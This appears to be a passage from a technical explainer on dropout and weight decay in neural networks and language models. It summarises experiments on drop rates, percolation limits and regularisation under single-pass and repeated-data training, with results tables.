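Srivastava and colleagues also varied the keep probability, p, in a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units and no dropout on the inputs. Test error was roughly flat for p from 0.4 to 0.8 and rose as p approached 1, where dropout has almost no effect. It also rose at low p, where training error was high too, a sign of underfitting. At p = 0.1, only about 205 of the 2,048 units in a layer take part in each update.

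Heavy dropout could do harm because its noise is too strong or because too few units survive. To distinguish these causes, the team widened the layers as they lowered p, the probability of keeping a unit, so that on average 256 units survived in each of the first two layers and 512 in the third. At p = 0.1, the layers had 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, and the test error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent when the width did not change with p.

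Much of the harm from heavy dropout therefore came from a shortage of units. Widening the layers didn't remove all of it, since the error was still lowest near p = 0.6, with p = 0.5 almost as good. Most of the widening was in the third layer, where the average number of units kept rose from 205 to 512, compared with 205 to 256 in each of the first two layers, so we can't tell whether every layer needs more units under heavy dropout.

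The drop rate is easy to choose in wide, fully connected networks because a broad range of values works about equally well. Smaller convolutional networks can be more sensitive to the choice. In Li and colleagues' DenseNet, a drop rate of 0.1 helped but 0.5 did harm.

With dropout, a much wider network did no worse on MNIST, even though it had more than a thousand parameters per training image. Srivastava and colleagues report an error of 1.06 per cent for three layers of 1,024 units with dropout and max-norm, and 0.95 per cent for two layers of 8,192. The difference is only 11 test images, which could be chance.

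### When dropout cuts every path

In a very narrow and deep network, dropout can remove a whole layer at once, and then nothing from the input reaches the output. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, calculated how often this happens. (Percolation theory originally described whether a fluid can find a way through a porous material.) If each of L hidden layers has W units and the drop rate is q, a layer loses all its units with probability $q^W$, so the chance that some path survives is

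$$(1 - q^W)^L.$$

At q = 0.5, a network with ten layers of three units has a 26 per cent chance of keeping a path from input to output. With ten units per layer, the chance rises to 99 per cent, but it falls to 38 per cent if the network has 1,000 of these layers instead of ten.

As networks get deeper, the critical width is

$$W = \frac{\log L}{\log (1/q)}.$$

If the width grows faster than the logarithm of the depth L, the chance that dropout leaves a path from input to output approaches 1, and if it grows more slowly, the chance approaches 0. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the critical width is about 10 units for 1,000 layers and 20 units for a million. DropConnect needs a width only on the order of the square root of log L, because to block every path it would have to remove all W² connections between two neighbouring layers of width W.

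If dropout leaves no path from input to output, the network learns nothing about the inputs from that update. In a network without biases, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Devlin and Sanders prove that the average distance the weights move during training is at most proportional to the chance of a path times the sum of the learning rates. A network with biases can still adjust its constant output, but Devlin and Sanders argue informally that its training can also break down.

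They leave open whether this ever happens in practice, but it seems very unlikely in ordinary fully connected networks. At q = 0.5, the probability that a layer of 1,024 units loses all of them is about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so cut paths can't explain why dropout slowed training on MNIST. In a residual network, shortcuts without dropout always leave a path open.

### One pass over the data

Developers often train large language models on so much text that they use each passage only once. Every batch is then new to the model, so the loss on that batch before the update estimates the loss on new data. Training this way leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

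Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that the developers of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a drop rate of 0.1, while those of more recent open models such as LLaMA report no dropout. To test whether leaving it out is right, the researchers trained BERT-base, which fills in masked words, and the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, which predicts the next word. They used drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

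The models trained without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. Without dropout, Pythia was also better at giving grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. After further training on specific tasks, the BERT model first trained without dropout was better at answering questions and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. That further training took two or three passes and used dropout in every case, so a model first trained without dropout can still benefit from, or at least tolerate, dropout later.

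The harm grew with the drop rate. In a separate test of the larger Pythia, averaged over three random seeds, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly and less stably than without dropout. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j*, Thomas (2026) reports that removing dropout from a small GPT-2-style model lowered its test loss from 3.692 to 3.641, which reduces perplexity by about 5 per cent. A better learning-rate schedule helped almost twice as much. These results come from one small model, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect in others.

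Early dropout didn't help here either, although it had slightly improved small vision Transformers. Liu, Bauer and Manning switched dropout off after 35 per cent of training, and the models still did worse than those that never had it. Pythia trained with dropout for about 78,000 updates. In the vision experiments, dropout made the gradients more accurate for only about the first 1,000 updates, so a much shorter phase might do less harm.

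The team also tested how easily BERT's factual knowledge can be changed. They swapped answers between facts of the same type, for example, giving one country's capital to another, and edited the model to produce the new answers. Edits made with MEND, which converts a fine-tuning gradient into a small, targeted weight change, succeeded significantly more often in models trained without dropout. Success rates did not differ significantly with ReFT, which alters the model's internal activations instead of its weights.

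Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them. But they measured only how often edits succeeded, and didn't look for the copies.

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay brought little benefit in a single pass over the training text but was useful in long runs with many passes over the same text. They trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words.

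*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in ordinary next-word models trained for a single pass, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than the usual 0.1 at every compute budget. A smaller increase may still be worthwhile, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the best decay was above 0.1 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and lower for models trained on more tokens per parameter.

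### Many passes over the same text

Good text is becoming scarce relative to the computing power available for training, so researchers have become interested in training models on the same text many times. This repetition brings back overfitting, which makes dropout useful again. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a next-word model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With the default weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, the model's loss on held-out text began to rise after about 28 passes, and its benchmark scores began to fall after about 84.

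The table gives accuracy in per cent on six benchmarks. One of them, Lambada, asks for the last word of a passage.

| Training method | All six | Lambada | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | 46.83 | 44.05 | 47.38 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 | 50.82 | 49.77 |
| Weight decay 0.1, dropout 0.1 | 51.30 | 56.63 | 50.23 |

Dropout in the feed-forward layers raised the average by 4.5 points, and stronger weight decay raised it by 3.1. Dropout's lead comes mostly from Lambada, and on the other five benchmarks the lead is less than half a point.

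The comparison may also understate the benefit of weight decay. Gao and colleagues tried weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and each increase improved the results, so the best value may be above 0.5. They tried the same three values for dropout in the feed-forward layers and found that 0.5 was too high, so their dropout search went past the best rate.

No run combined dropout with a decay above 0.1, so the experiment did not test whether the gains are additive. The table has three of the four results needed for that test. The missing one is for a model with both dropout and a decay of 0.5, which would score 54.4 if the gains were additive.

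The effect also depended on where the random masks were applied. Dropout in the attention layers, even at a rate of 0.1, stopped the loss on held-out text from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores. Token dropout, which hides whole words of the input, prevented overfitting at rates of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.1. Gao and colleagues also drew a new rate between 0 and 1 for each passage, as diffusion language models do. This gave an average score of about 48, almost the same as a diffusion model's. They conclude that diffusion models cope well with repeated text mainly because of the random masking.

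### How much weight decay repetition calls for

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues searched much further for the best weight decay. They trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
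| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best decay for the two larger models is about 30 times the usual 0.1 and far stronger than anything Gao and colleagues tried. AdamW multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so at the peak learning rate each step shrinks the weights of the 600-million-parameter model by 0.32 per cent, compared with 0.015 per cent for a decay of 0.5 in Gao and colleagues' model. The two experiments differ in the amount of data and the length of training, so their best values need not match, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that 0.5 was the best decay for Gao and colleagues' model.

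With the usual weight decay, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even with a tuned learning rate and number of passes. Larger models always did better once the weight decay was tuned as well. Extrapolating that trend gives a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

Averaging separately trained models improved on this. Kim, Kotha and colleagues averaged the models' scores for each possible next word, which gives the same normalised geometric mean that dropout approximates. An average of three 300-million-parameter models beat the predicted 3.43, and the predicted limit for an unlimited number of them was 3.34. When the team tuned the settings for the average instead of a single model, the best settings used less weight decay and more passes, and the predicted limit fell to 3.27.

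Weight decay and averaging therefore overlap, since averaged models need less decay, but averaging clearly helps even when the decay is well tuned. If dropout also helps by averaging, it might likewise improve on well-tuned weight decay. We would expect it to help less than averaging separately trained models, though, because its thinned networks share weights and tend to make the same mistakes.

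Lovelace and colleagues measured how the cost of repetition depends on weight decay. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repeated text lowers the loss as much as new text would, but it also adds an overfitting term,

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U},$$

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. The constant P measures how badly a training method copes with repetition. For a model with 500 million parameters and six passes over 250 million tokens, the term is 5 × 2 × P, or 10P. In a single pass it is zero.

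Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 per cent. Since the stronger decay also raises the single-pass loss, it helps only when the data are repeated enough times. The table gives perplexities for both settings. For each setting, Lovelace and colleagues used a more detailed version of the formula to find the best model size and number of passes, then trained that model. The amount of computation is the total number of arithmetic operations in training.

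| Different tokens | Computation | Decay 0.1 | Decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With 10¹⁹ operations, the stronger decay lowered perplexity by 2.8 points on the smaller collection but raised it slightly on the larger one, which had twice as much text. The best decay thus depends on repetition much as the best drop rate does, and a strength that works well for one pass can work badly for ten.

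### Random masking on top of strong weight decay

If strong weight decay already prevents most overfitting, random masking may add no further benefit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It first compares a next-word model with a diffusion model, which masks words at random during training. Both models had 257 million parameters and trained on 100 million unique tokens. The table gives their losses on held-out text.

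| Model | Decay 0.1 | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss. Strong weight decay removed that advantage because it lowered the next-word model's loss by 0.46 and the diffusion model's by only 0.12. Random masking and weight decay therefore seem to prevent much of the same overfitting.

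However, the table isn't an exact test of whether the gains add up. The diffusion model has a different task from the next-word model, and its figure is only an upper limit on its true loss. The team also tuned the strong weight decay for the next-word model and reused it unchanged for the diffusion model.

Their second experiment avoids these problems by adding masking to the next-word model itself. The new method, masked-input regularisation, adds a term to the loss:

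$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $x$ is a passage of text and $\tilde{x}$ is the same passage with some words masked at random. The model predicts each next word twice, once from the complete preceding text and once from the masked version. This resembles dropout on the inputs, except that it masks whole words and always trains on the complete text as well.

Masking lowered the loss for all five model sizes and all five random seeds. The gain was about 0.006 for the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, and about 0.03 for the two largest. With 1.4 billion parameters, the average loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The largest model also improved on six of eight benchmark measures. On computer code, for which they hadn't tuned any settings, masking lowered the loss by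 0.008 to 0.020.

The team tuned the weight decay first, so the gain is good evidence that random masking can add something that weight decay can't. Masking requires extra computation because each batch goes through the model twice. But the team had also tuned the number of passes over the data for the models without masking, so longer training alone would probably not have given the same gain.

The extra gain from masking is small compared with the gain from weight decay. Masking lowers the loss by 0.03, which cuts perplexity by 3 per cent, while strong decay in the 257-million-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.46, which cuts perplexity by 37 per cent. Xu and colleagues kept the decay they had chosen for models without masking, so tuning the two together might do somewhat better. They didn't try masking with a decay of 0.1, so we don't know how much it would help there or whether the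 two gains are additive.

There is less evidence about adding ordinary dropout to strong weight decay. Q Labs (2026) runs a public contest for training language models on limited data. Its first baseline, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, used a drop rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 1.6. Its developers found that dropout improved the results on top of heavy weight decay. This agrees with the masking experiment, but a baseline that uses both methods doesn't show how much dropout contributed. None of these studies tuned dropout and weight decay both separately and together on repeated text.

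### Repeated passes over specialised text

Developers also often repeat data when they train an existing language model further on a small collection of specialised text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, compared several regularisers in this setting. They mixed 20 million tokens of mathematics with a large supply of general text, so their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the mathematics about 90 times. The table gives that model's average accuracy in per cent.

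| Method | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added regulariser | 44.52 | 52.84 |
| Weight decay | 44.74 | 52.40 |
| Dropout in hidden layers | 45.00 | 51.38 |
| Token dropout | 44.78 | 52.42 |
| Entropy-guided token dropout | 45.54 | 53.34 |

These gains in mathematics are at most one point, much less than the 3.1 and 4.5 points that Gao and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues took each method's results from the point in training where it did best on mathematics, and this early stopping had already provided most of the benefit. The model without an added regulariser peaked early and then got rapidly worse, so a comparison at the end of training would have made dropout look far more useful.

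Dropout in the hidden layers lowered the model's score on the general tests by 1.5 points. In a similar experiment with computer code, the drop was 6.4 points, almost entirely because the score on a test of following instructions fell from 42.4 to 13.5. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly better on the general tests with dropout, though it did not improve in mathematics.

Wang and colleagues' own method, entropy-guided token dropout, masks only words that the original model predicts easily. It starts with very little masking, increases it as the risk of overfitting grows, and doesn't mask the general text. In a separate comparison, masking easy words gave 45.3 per cent accuracy in mathematics, while masking hard words and masking random words each gave 44.8 per cent. These differences are small, and the results don't show how much accuracy varied between runs. The researchers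 didn't test any of the regularisers together.

Heavier masking can improve the loss while making the answers less accurate. Raising the maximum masking rate from 0 to 0.4 lowered the best loss on held-out text from 0.704 to 0.670, and the model could go through the mathematics data more than 125 times, instead of 25, before that loss began to rise. But accuracy was highest at a maximum rate of 0.1, and at 0.4 it was 1.6 points lower than with no masking. The drop rate or weight decay that gives the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one for the model's intended tasks.
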